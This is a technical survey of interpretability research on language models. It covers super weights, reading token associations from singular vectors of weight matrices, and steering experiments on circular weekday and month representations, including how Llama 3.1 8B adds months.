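Some weights matter far more than their share of the histogram suggests. Yu and colleagues found individual weights, called "super weights", whose removal makes a language model useless. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set the published super weights to zero. Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B and 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B. By contrast, *SparseGPT* (2023) describes a method that removes at least half of the weights in large GPT-type models with little loss of accuracy.

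Super weights tend to be in the output matrices of feed-forward blocks, where they produce extremely large activations. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest activations in all 1,000 text samples that Subramanian and colleagues tried. Since these weights act on every input and removing them spoils predictions generally, they probably don't store particular meanings.

Size alone does not identify super weights. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights in five other models and found no measurable effect. They conclude that not all language models have this weakness, but the test doesn't establish that. They looked for the largest weights rather than the ones that produce extreme activations, so they may have missed the super weights.

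They also tried fine-tuning the OLMo models by training only their largest weights, between 100 and 8,192 of them. Accuracy on a four-option science test fell to about 25%, the level of guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights from the same type of matrix in OLMo-1B, accuracy rose from 61% to 64%. So training the weights that are essential to a model can be a poor way to add new knowledge.

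### Traces of a model's history

Weights can reveal a lot about how a model was made. For example, the embedding table of Pythia-160M contains padding rows that belong to no token, so training only shrinks them. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compared each padding row after the first training step with the same row at the end of training, and reports a cosine similarity above 0.999999997 in three variants of the model. Comparing which rare tokens' rows are still untouched at each stage also shows whether two models saw their training data in the same order.

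Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the training method also affects singular value decompositions. Their structure is very different after ordinary fine-tuning than after LoRA, a less resource-intensive method that leaves the original matrix unchanged and trains a low-rank matrix added to it. According to *Who Built This Model?* (2026), comparing singular directions, unlike methods based on magnitudes, can distinguish versions of one base model that were fine-tuned on different amounts of data.

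### Do models share a weight subspace?

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues claim in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) that networks of the same design converge on the same few directions in their weights "regardless of initialization, task, or domain". They analysed more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, 500 vision transformers and 50 versions of Llama 3 8B. For each layer, they stacked the matrices from all models and used SVD to find the leading principal components. They could then rebuild each model from these shared directions and its own coefficients.

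The rebuilt models often worked well. Five vision transformers that had played no part in finding the directions scored 87.8% after rebuilding, compared with 91.3% before. The Mistral adapters for nine held-out tasks originally scored 73.7 on a measure of overlap with the reference answers. The rebuilt versions came close only when the directions came from a large number of other adapters:

| Adapters used to find the directions | Score after rebuilding |
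|---|---|
| 50 | 55.8 |
| 150 | 66.1 |
| 250 | 71.9 |
| 450 | 72.3 |

But all 500 adapters belong to the same Mistral model, and the Llama models are fine-tuned versions of one base model. Dozens of the 177 GPT-2 models in another comparison are versions of a single system, GPT2SP, for different software projects. Models with a common starting point are likely to share directions. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that fine-tuning largely preserves the role of each hidden neuron. Training also changes a weight matrix by a combination of the activations that enter it, and for all 500 adapters those activations come from nearly the same network.

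Networks that start from different random weights are a harder test, because their neurons end up in different orders. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that two such networks can compute the same function and still be far apart in weight space. Kaushik and colleagues tested nine image classifiers trained from scratch on different datasets. Rebuilding them from shared directions lowered their average accuracy only from 81.0% to 77.9%. A common starting point can't explain this result, but nine vision models are weak support for a claim about neural networks in general. Kaushik and colleagues also say their theory does not prove that the subspace is universal.

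Even if it were, the models would not necessarily store the same meanings. The rebuilt models differ in their coefficients, and Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that the directions they share are hard to interpret. For language models, a better test of the hypothesis would use many models pretrained from different random weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* confirms that three variants of Pythia-160M were pretrained this way, but a convincing test would need far more.

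## Reading word associations from directions in weight matrices

Unlike its singular values, a weight matrix's singular vectors show which inputs the matrix responds to and what it writes. Many of these vectors are directions in the residual stream, so researchers can compare them with the vectors for tokens. This gives a list of words for each direction, often with an obvious theme such as politics or cold weather. Researchers can make these lists without running any text through the model.

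### From a direction to a list of tokens

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a matrix that writes to the residual stream, such as W_out in a feed-forward block.
2. Compute its SVD and pick an output direction, u.
3. Take the dot product of u with every column of the unembedding matrix, W_U.
4. List the tokens with the highest scores and those with the lowest.

Step 3 is the calculation the model does after its last layer, applied to part of a weight matrix instead of an activation.

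Suppose a model has two dimensions and three tokens, with unembedding vectors (2, 1) for "ice", (1, 2) for "snow" and (−2, −2) for "fire". The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1, and the corresponding output directions are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71).

| Output direction | Strength | "ice" | "snow" | "fire" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | 3 | 2.12 | 2.12 | −2.83 |
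| (0.71, −0.71) | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |

The stronger direction separates cold from hot, and the weaker one separates "ice" from "snow". The choice of positive end is arbitrary, because reversing both the input and output directions leaves the piece unchanged, so both ends of the list are worth reading.

For a matrix that reads from the stream, such as W_in, the comparison uses the input direction instead. A high score for "ice" then means the matrix responds when the stream vector resembles the vector for "ice". An untied model has separate input and output tables, so one has to choose between them for this comparison. Most of the work described here uses GPT-2, which has a single table for both.

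### Attention heads and feed-forward memories

An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by its value and output matrices, so one can trace its direct effect from one token to another by multiplying four matrices:

W_E W_V W_O W_U

The result is a table with a row and a column for every token. The entry for "ice" and "snow" is the amount by which the score for "snow" rises if the head gives all its attention to "ice". If W_V W_O is the matrix from the example and the model uses one table for input and output, the entries are:

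| Attended token | "ice" | "snow" | "fire" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ice" | 14 | 13 | −18 |
| "snow" | 13 | 14 | −18 |
| "fire" | −18 | −18 | 24 |

This head favours the word it attends to and related words. The calculation leaves out normalization and all the other layers. It also leaves out the query and key matrices, which determine whether the head attends to "ice".

The full table would have about 2.5 billion entries for GPT-2. But W_V W_O has a rank of at most 64 in each head, so 64 pairs of singular vectors contain the same information.

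One can score the rows of a feed-forward block's W_out directly, without an SVD. Geva and colleagues described these blocks as key–value memories, with each neuron's column of W_in as the key and its row of W_out as the value. In the example, a neuron with the value (1, 1) would raise the scores of "ice" and "snow" by 3 each and lower that of "fire" by 4. But the block adds up the values of thousands of neurons, so it may not raise the scores of the same words as any one neuron does.

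### How researchers judged the lists

Dar and colleagues applied the same projection to other weight matrices in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022). One direction they list has "crap", "stupid" and "incompetence" at one end and "pioneering", "welcomes" and "milestone" at the other. Another has much the same insults at one end but mostly punctuation and fragments such as "egu", "iann" and "uania" at the other. Someone who saw only the insults in the second direction might wrongly conclude that it also runs from insult to praise.

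In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black of the company Conjecture argued that single neurons are the wrong unit because most of them respond to several unrelated things. They used the singular vectors of weight matrices instead and found much clearer lists of tokens. In one late attention head of GPT-2 medium, the directions had themes such as writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. In another head, one direction had words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other. The list for the leading singular vector was usually just the most common or the rarest tokens.

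They estimated that 70 to 80% of the 50 leading singular vectors in the later layers were interpretable. To measure this more systematically, they read the lists for 40 directions in each of the 24 W_in matrices. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80% of its tokens fitted one meaning, and rejected directions that mixed several meanings. They labelled all 960 directions in about six hours, or about 22 seconds each. The share of interpretable directions rose with depth, and most in the first few layers were unreadable.

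Millidge and Black also had GPT-3 label the lists. Its labels tended to describe themes that weren't there, so they gave it mostly negative examples and used a second prompt to check its answers. In the hand labels, directions in the middle of the ranking were the most readable. GPT-3's labels did not show this pattern, which Millidge and Black called a major inconsistency.

As a control, they applied the method to random matrices and found no themes, so the lists are unlikely to be due to chance. But the control doesn't show that singular vectors are better than other directions in the same trained matrix. The themes may also be just word associations. Im and colleagues' formula for the value matrix early in training depends only on text statistics, and it would already link words that occur in the same contexts.

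More recently, however, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. This doesn't directly contradict Millidge and Black, since a small group of neurons could account for a behaviour even if each neuron's token list is a mixture.

Xue and Andrzejak return to singular vectors in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (ICML 2026). They split the feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 models into "detector–effector units", each made of two singular vectors. The first detects a pattern in the input and controls how much of the second the matrix writes to its output. They then measure each unit's direct contribution to predictions. They report that this is orders of magnitude faster than training a substitute model such as a sparse autoencoder, and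 that it stays faithful to the original weights. The speed is plausible because an SVD requires no training. Faithfulness is a weaker argument for the method, because a matrix can be split exactly into rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, and most of these splits are meaningless.

### Clear lists that don't affect the task

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) tested which singular directions GPT-2 small needs for three tasks. The first was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The second was to add the right pronoun to sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't". The third was to complete a year so that it is later than one already given.

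They scaled the contribution of each singular direction in the attention and feed-forward matrices by a mask, a number between 0 and 1. They then trained the masks to preserve the model's predictions while keeping as few directions as possible.

| Task | Directions removed | Agreement with the full model's predictions | Accuracy, reduced / full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 91% | 77% | 0.70 / 0.79 |
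| Pronouns | 97% | 86% | 0.75 / 0.77 |
| Years | 95% | 33% | not reported |

Ahmad and colleagues write that they could prune over 95% of directions on the last two tasks with minimal impact, but 33% agreement on years is a large loss. In the feed-forward and value–output matrices, the "removed" directions still operate, but on activations from a slightly altered prompt. The experiment therefore identifies the directions that distinguish the two prompts, not all the directions the model needs to write a sentence.

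The pronoun task shows why a clear token list isn't enough. The last two columns give the average activation of each direction, meaning how much of its input pattern was present:

| Direction | Top tokens | Strength | Mask | "He" prompts | "She" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 7 | His, his, He, he | 8.87 | 1.00 | 0.12 | −0.45 |
| Layer 10, head 9 | her, she, She, herself | 9.15 | 1.00 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
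| Layer 11, head 7 | herself, Her, her, hers | 22.07 | 0.00001 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The direction in layer 11 has an obviously feminine token list and by far the greatest strength. But it pushes towards feminine words by almost the same amount whether the sentence is about David or Mary, so it can't help the model choose between the pronouns. A token list describes what a direction does when it is active, but only the activations show when it is active.

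Ahmad and colleagues then replaced the activations of the gender directions with their averages for the opposite gender. This changed 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". After the swap, both kinds of prompt favoured "she" by about one logit on average. The swap had nearly erased the difference between them rather than reversing it, which suggests that other parts of the model also carry information about gender. All the predictions flipped only when the researchers also made the swapped activations five times as strong, much stronger than they ever are without intervention.

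### When singular vectors match features

Singular vectors are always at right angles to one another, while features in superposition are not, so it is surprising that the two ever match. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) studies this in a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions, where each token is a sum of feature vectors. The model has to recover which features a token contains, and an attention head has to attend from a query token to a key token when the query token contains one particular feature and the key token contains another.

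After training, the head's combined query–key matrix had one large singular value, and its two singular vectors lined up with the two features. The two features had also moved to right angles with the other 18, which reduces interference when the model recovers the features. In a larger version with 100 features and 20 pairs, all 20 pairs lined up with singular vectors, in order of importance to the head.

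Franco and colleagues proved that, for a single pair, the leading singular vector on the query side points along

Σ⁻¹x

where x is the query feature and Σ is the sum of wwᵀ over all the feature vectors w. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, this is simply the direction of x. If Σ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and x is (1, 1), the singular vector points along (0.25, 1), and its cosine with x is 0.86. When the researchers fixed the features and spread them about as unevenly as they estimated for GPT-2, the average cosine stayed above 0.75.

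Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested the alignment indirectly. An attention score is a sum with one term for each pair of singular vectors. If singular vectors match features, a head that attends to a token because of one or two features should get most of its score from one or two terms. On the task with Mary and John, the relevant heads of a trained Pythia-160M typically needed only one to four terms to reach the attended token's score relative to the other tokens. This count may be too low, because negative terms can cancel positive ones. If the terms are 5, 4, −4 and −3, for example, the total is 2, and the first term alone exceeds it, so the count is one.

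A separate measure of concentration doesn't depend on this count. Concentration increased during training, but it disappeared in a good control, where the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors and kept the singular values. The SVD therefore picks out directions that matter for these heads, and a few large singular values can't explain the result.

The largest terms often came from some of the smallest singular values. Anyone who reads only the leading singular vectors could therefore miss the ones a head relies on. Franco and colleagues didn't translate the directions into tokens, so their results support the choice of directions but not any particular interpretation of them. *Talking Heads* (2024) had already found that heads in different layers pass information to each other along such directions.

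### A linear map for each input

All these methods analyse one matrix at a time and ignore the nonlinear steps between matrices. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, includes those steps by computing a separate linear map for each input. He runs the model on a prompt and records the attention shares, the divisors in the normalization steps and the nonlinear part of each activation function. Treating these as constants leaves a linear calculation:

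y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₖxₖ

Here xᵢ is the token embedding at position i, Jᵢ is a matrix for that position, and y is the final activation.

For example, the activation function Swish multiplies x by σ(x). When x is 2, σ(x) is 0.88, so the output is 1.76. Freezing the factor at 0.88 means multiplying every input by 0.88, which is exact when x is 2. When x is −2, however, it gives −1.76 instead of the correct −0.24.

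Golden tested models with up to 70 billion parameters from several families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The maps reproduced y with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision and one in a thousand at 16-bit precision. This accuracy confirms that the calculation is correct, but it isn't evidence about how the model works, since many other matrices turn the same inputs into the same output. Golden's maps are more informative than most of these because they follow the model's own operations, but they don't show how changing the prompt would alter the attention shares.

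A few singular vectors dominate the maps, and these can be turned into tokens as before. Llama 3.1 8B predicts "Golden" after "The bridge out of Marin is the". For this prompt, the leading output directions gave mostly gibberish in layer 14, but words such as "bridge", "toll", "Marin" and "Oakland" by layer 20. Golden left the early layers out of his tables because their token lists were unintelligible.

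If a few directions dominate a map, the activation it produces will lie mostly along them, so the tokens associated with those directions are bound to resemble the model's next output. A simple check would be to multiply each layer's activation directly by the unembedding matrix, a method called the logit lens, and see whether the singular vectors add any information beyond that.

Golden also used the map for "The Golden Gate" to steer models on other prompts, where the map is no longer exact. One model described a painting of the bridge, and another invented a trail named after it in the Grand Canyon. He calls these pilot results. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* applies the same approach to models with up to 14 billion parameters and describes it as local and somewhat computationally intensive.

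### Where token lists mislead

**Superposition.** An SVD cannot give each feature its own direction when a matrix writes more features than there are dimensions to hold them. Suppose a matrix writes "ice", "rain" and "fire" with equal strength along three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. An SVD can return only two directions for that plane. If one of them has "ice" at one end, it has a mixture of "rain" and "fire" at the other, and the second direction contrasts "rain" with "fire". Researchers can check for this problem by fitting a sparse dictionary, which can contain more directions than dimensions, to the same weight vectors and comparing the word lists from the two methods. They can also plant known features in a small model, as Franco and colleagues did.

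**Similar singular values.** In the same example, the two singular values are equal, so any two perpendicular directions are equally valid. When singular values are merely close, a small change to the weights can turn the singular vectors a lot. A matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has its singular vectors along the axes. Changing the two zeros to 0.01 turns them by 32 degrees, whereas the same change to a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) turns them by only 0.3 degrees. Adding a little noise to the weights and recomputing the word lists tests for this problem. If a list changes, the individual directions with similar singular values are not meaningful, only the space they span.

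**Early layers.** A direction written in layer 2 passes through all the later layers before it reaches the unembedding matrix, and those layers may turn it into something else. To test a list, one can add the direction to the residual stream, let the model continue, and check whether the scores of the listed tokens rise. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, did this for directions in Gemma 2 2B, which they got by dividing each matrix into blocks of columns and applying an SVD to each block. They report the rank correlation between the token scores of a direction and its actual effect on the logits:

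| Layers | Feed-forward output | Attention output |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 (last) | 0.91 | 0.75 |

In the first six layers, token lists for the feed-forward output give practically no information about its effect. The high values in the last layer are unsurprising, because little computation happens between that layer and the unembedding matrix.

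Manvi and Tajreen, who work for a company called Aquin Labs, report as their main result that all 182 matrices they tested passed their checks. That result deserves less weight than this table because their procedure tried several settings for each matrix and kept the best passing one. The steering check also required a correlation of only 0.05, or a similarly small overlap in top tokens, and they waived it for the first six layers.

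The pieces of W_in don't act independently, because their outputs are added together before going through a nonlinear activation function. If one piece adds 1 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 1, the neuron stays off, although the first piece alone would have switched it on. A token list for either piece can't show this. One can test a token list by removing its piece, running the model on ordinary text, and checking whether the predictions change as the list suggests. Golden's maps show the combined effect of all the pieces for a single prompt.

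A model has thousands of directions, and people are good at finding a theme in fifteen words, so choosing directions after reading their lists can be misleading. Researchers should choose which directions to read before seeing any lists. They should also add lists made by randomly rotating the leading singular vectors of the same matrix among themselves, and have people rate all the lists without knowing which are which. If the rotated lists do just as well, the theme belongs to the matrix as a whole and the SVD has added nothing. A stricter test is to show raters the top of a list and ask which of two other tokens scores higher on that direction. A vague theme such as "news" will often fail this test, even if it seems to fit the words at the top.

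## Evidence that a model uses the geometry

To show that a model uses a pattern in its vectors, researchers have to change the pattern and see what happens to the output. A clear list of words or a successful probe is not enough. The circular arrangement of weekdays or months is a good test case. Several groups studied it in 2026, all in Llama 3.1 8B, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

### Criteria for a representation

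The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform a task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation can be wrong about the property for a particular input.

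A probe that predicts well on new inputs is enough to meet the information criterion. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers remove it from the activation, leave the rest unchanged, and check whether the model does worse.

Harding measures the information in a single activation by the entropy of a probe's prediction, where lower entropy means more information. If a probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 and "singular" 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. At 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit, and the prediction gives no information about which is correct. The intervention has to raise the entropy for every successful probe that might resemble the way later layers use the activation. If it raises the entropy for only one probe, later layers may still use the information along another direction.

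Removing one property from an activation without changing anything else is difficult. Suppose BERT correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". If an edit that removes grammatical number makes the two equally likely, that would suggest BERT was using number, but the edit could also have damaged information about which noun is the subject.

The misrepresentation criterion is meant to explain errors. In one of Harding's examples, BERT misclassifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. Yetman leaves this criterion out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain success or failure. He also thinks a general account of representation should not be relative to a task, whereas Harding's is. A task-relative account has a practical advantage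 for the circle of months, because a model could use the circle for one kind of question and not another.

### Steering around the circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues described the circles in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). When they moved an activation to another day's place on the circle, the model's answers changed to match on questions such as "What day comes two days after Monday?"

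This shows that the model uses the vector to tell which day the question is about, but not that it uses the circle, because moving Monday to Thursday's place would have the same effect if the seven days were arranged at random. To test whether the model uses the arrangement, researchers have to look at what happens at points between the days, or at how the model gets from one day to another.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied the space between a model's representations of the days of the week. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. It is also a loop, because the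 model gives most of the probability not assigned to the correct answer to the days next to it.

They then replaced the activation with points on the way from one day to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. On a perfect circle of seven days, the midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday lies 22% of the radius from the centre, so it is far from every day. The probability moved steadily through the days in between when the points followed the curve, but on the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. In some of the tasks, the straight line also made unrelated tokens more likely than any token of the right kind.

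To measure how unnatural the outputs were, the researchers computed their distance from the loop of ordinary outputs, using

d(p, q) = −log Σᵢ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

and added it up along the path. Two identical sets of probabilities have a distance of 0, while (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) have a distance of 0.11. They also ran the test in reverse. Starting from a path along the loop of outputs, they searched for activations that would produce it, and checked how closely these followed the curve in activation space.

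| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance from ordinary outputs, curved path | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Total distance from ordinary outputs, straight path | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Match with the activation curve (R²), reverse search | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Match with the activation curve (R²), straight path | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

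On average, the curved path kept the outputs 2.8 times closer to ordinary ones. The reverse search is more impressive because it targeted a path of outputs and still arrived at roughly the same curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), by some of the same researchers, also reports that steering along a straight line pushes predictions much further from the intended distribution than steering along a fitted curve.

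These results are a good reason to steer along curves, but they are weaker evidence of how the model works out its answer. Layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, and the researchers grouped the activations by the correct answer, not by the day in the question. Activations that late affect the output scores fairly directly, so if the outputs form a loop, we would expect the activations that produce them to form one too.

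### Between the days

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered in layer 2 instead, before most of the computation. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", moved the activation at "Monday" around the ring in equal increments, and measured the effect at the final full stop. The output hardly changed while the activation was near a day, then changed quickly on the way to the next one. This stepwise pattern became more pronounced in later layers. It also appeared with Wurgaft and colleagues' own prompts, so the smooth transitions seem to depend on steering late.

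The researchers also measured how much a tiny change to the layer-2 activation alters the activation in layer 28. This sensitivity was lowest at the seven days and along a line running outwards from each. Earlier work had found low sensitivity where activations normally occur, which suggests that they rarely occur between these lines. The scores of the weekday tokens account for much of the pattern, though a weaker version remained without them. Gupta and colleagues say it is not yet clear how reliably low sensitivity identifies normal activations.

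If the ring were continuous, the space between Monday and Tuesday might represent the time of day. Engels and colleagues found that early times move the activation slightly towards the previous day and late times towards the next. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

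They then tested whether the model uses these shifts, with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. An equally large push along the part of the early–late difference that lies off the ring moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore uses information about the time of day but gets almost none of it from the position on the ring.

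The space between days could also represent uncertainty about which day it is. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near the line from the ring's centre to one of the two days, and moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain. For pairs of days two days apart, its distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius. In ordinary web text, the preceding words shifted all seven days together and left their arrangement mostly unchanged.

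By Harding's criteria, the positions of the seven days carry information that the model uses, but the positions between them fail the test for use with time of day, the only property tested directly. This may be specific to weekdays, since there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether continuous properties, such as colour, behave differently.

### How Llama 3.1 adds months

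Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not start at August and go six steps round the circle, which would be the obvious way to use it.

To locate the calculation, they searched for a small subspace of the activations, eight-dimensional for months, where copying only that part from one prompt to another should change the answer predictably. For example, copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December. At the last token, copying the month worked over 95% of the time just before the feed-forward block of layer 18. Just after the block, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, but copying the answer worked almost every time. The block therefore combines the month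 with the number. Probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer at this position until layers 22 to 25.

Copying activations between questions about months and ordinary sums gave the clearest evidence. When the researchers copied the activation for the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying from "six months after August" into a sum produced 14, or sometimes 114. Across all copies from months into sums, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. The copied activation also distinguished 9 from 21, although both lead to September.

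The model does use circles for the sum itself, but their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 instead of 12. On the circle with period 10, 14 is four-tenths of the way round, in the same place as 4 and 24. On the circle with period 2, it is in the same place as every other even number. Together, its positions on the circles identify the number. Feucht and colleagues fitted probes for these circles on ordinary addition, then used them to change answers about months, weekdays and hours. For example, changing the sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The steering generally worked, but the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, so other information in the activation probably counteracts the change.

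Only 28 of the neurons in layer 18, about 0.2%, do most of this computation. They fall into groups, each of which writes to a circle with a particular period. Switching off these 28 neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the block instead reduced it only to 86%. Two of the 28 track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model more often confused the right answer with neighbouring numbers.

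When the model answered a question about months incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", copying the activation into an addition problem still produced the correct total (here 30) in 63% of cases. In those cases the model represented the sum correctly and made the error later, when converting it to a month. Any misrepresentation that explains these errors must therefore occur after the addition.

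This is strong evidence that Llama 3.1 does not add months by moving around the circle of months. The model could still use the circle when converting 14 to February, a step that Feucht and colleagues did not analyse. They also tested only one model, and only on questions that require counting forwards.

*The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) shows why interventions were necessary. The study compared the activations for the numbers 1 to 9 in different tasks, including counting, comparison and arithmetic, in BERT, GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models. When the researchers rotated, shifted and rescaled the numbers' arrangement in one task to fit the arrangement in another, the average mismatch was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers. But most tasks used different directions. In the mathematical Qwen model, the main components for one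 task usually explained less than 20% of the variance in another.

Models therefore seem to keep the relations between numbers and move the whole arrangement from task to task. Some of the other evidence is weaker. In the same Qwen model, the odd–even direction was at 88.8 degrees to the direction for size, which Hu and colleagues interpret as independent encoding, but random directions in such a large space are also nearly at right angles. Unlike Feucht and colleagues' copying experiments, these are all measurements of similarity, so they can't show which of the arrangements a model calculates with.

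### Adding emotion and pain directions

When Sofroniew and colleagues added emotion directions to models' activations, and Tagliabue and colleagues added a pain direction, the models' behavior changed. This is stronger evidence of use than decoding, because adding a direction that later layers don't use would have no effect, even if a probe could decode it accurately.

What the directions represent is less clear. Some steering vectors lie close to particular tokens. The vector for short-sighted choices, for example, was close to "immediate". A direction for despair could likewise make gloomy words more likely, and the model would then continue the gloomy text it had begun. A change in the model's decisions, in a reply without emotional words, is therefore better evidence that the direction represents despair than a change in tone.

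Adding a direction also doesn't show that the model ordinarily relies on it. Harding's test would require that removing the information make the model worse at something, such as predicting what a frightened character does next. Passing that test would show that the model uses a representation of fear or pain, but not that it feels either.

### How a successful intervention can mislead

**Steering varies between inputs.** Steering vectors often have the intended effect on average but do nothing, or the opposite, on some inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) investigates why, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. A steering vector is usually the average difference between pairs of activations, one with the behaviour and one without. Steering was more reliable when these differences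 pointed in similar directions and when the vector clearly separated activations with the behaviour from those without it.

The circle of days is an extreme case of inconsistent differences. The step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, and the seven steps add up to zero because they lead back to Monday. So no single vector can mean "one day later". Braun concludes more generally that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

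Braun also made vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, so a vector's success doesn't prove that it is the model's own direction for the behaviour. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this as one of three common weaknesses in causal claims about features. The other two are that an intervention often affects several behaviours at once, and that it may work on one input but not on a similar one. They cite a refusal feature that researchers found in chat conversations but that didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

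**Strong steering can produce activations that never occur otherwise.** The model's response to them may reveal little about how it usually works. The middle of the circle of days is one example, and the tenfold enlargement of Feucht and colleagues' number circles may be another. Strong steering can also make the model's text worse. A random change of the same size is a useful control, and it had almost no effect in Gupta and colleagues' experiment on the time of day.

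**Copying a subspace can switch on a dormant path.** Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). In a simple example, an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for "he" sentences and −1 for "she" sentences, but no later layer uses it. The second is used by later layers but is 0 for every ordinary sentence. So neither coordinate helps the model choose a pronoun.

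Now copy only the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71), from a "she" sentence into a "he" sentence:

(1, 0) + (−0.71 − 0.71) v = (0, −1)

The second coordinate changes from 0 to −1, the later layers respond, and the model may switch to "she". The diagonal therefore seems to control gender, although the model never uses it that way. Copying each coordinate separately reveals the problem, because neither copy has any effect.

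Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers good explanations, and that the cases Makelov and colleagues found in practice came from how they trained and evaluated their subspaces. A small change to the example shows how a good explanation can look similar. If ordinary "he" sentences have the activation (1, 1) and "she" sentences (−1, −1), the diagonal still includes the first coordinate, which no later layer reads. But copying along the diagonal now turns (1, 1) into (−1, −1), an activation that occurs in ordinary text, and the model does use the second coordinate. A direction can therefore include an unread coordinate and still give a good explanation, provided the part that later layers read also varies with the property in ordinary text.

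Feucht and colleagues found their subspaces by training them for a predicted effect, so the objection applies to their copying experiments. Their other evidence makes an illusion unlikely. The 28 neurons are active in ordinary runs, and accuracy falls sharply without them. The probes for the number circles were trained only on addition, not to change answers about months.

### Three views of the geometry

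There is a strong case that the months' geometry is a by-product of text statistics. Co-occurrence alone produces their circular arrangement, which also appears in static word vectors and in networks that never count. Llama 3.1 has the circle too, yet it adds months with the same neurons it uses for ordinary numbers. If the geometry is a by-product, a shape should appear wherever the statistics favour it, whether or not any task needs it. Rearranging the months should also do little harm, as long as they stay distinct and the layers that read them are adjusted. Steering experiments don't test this second prediction, because they move an activation within the arrangement without changing the arrangement.

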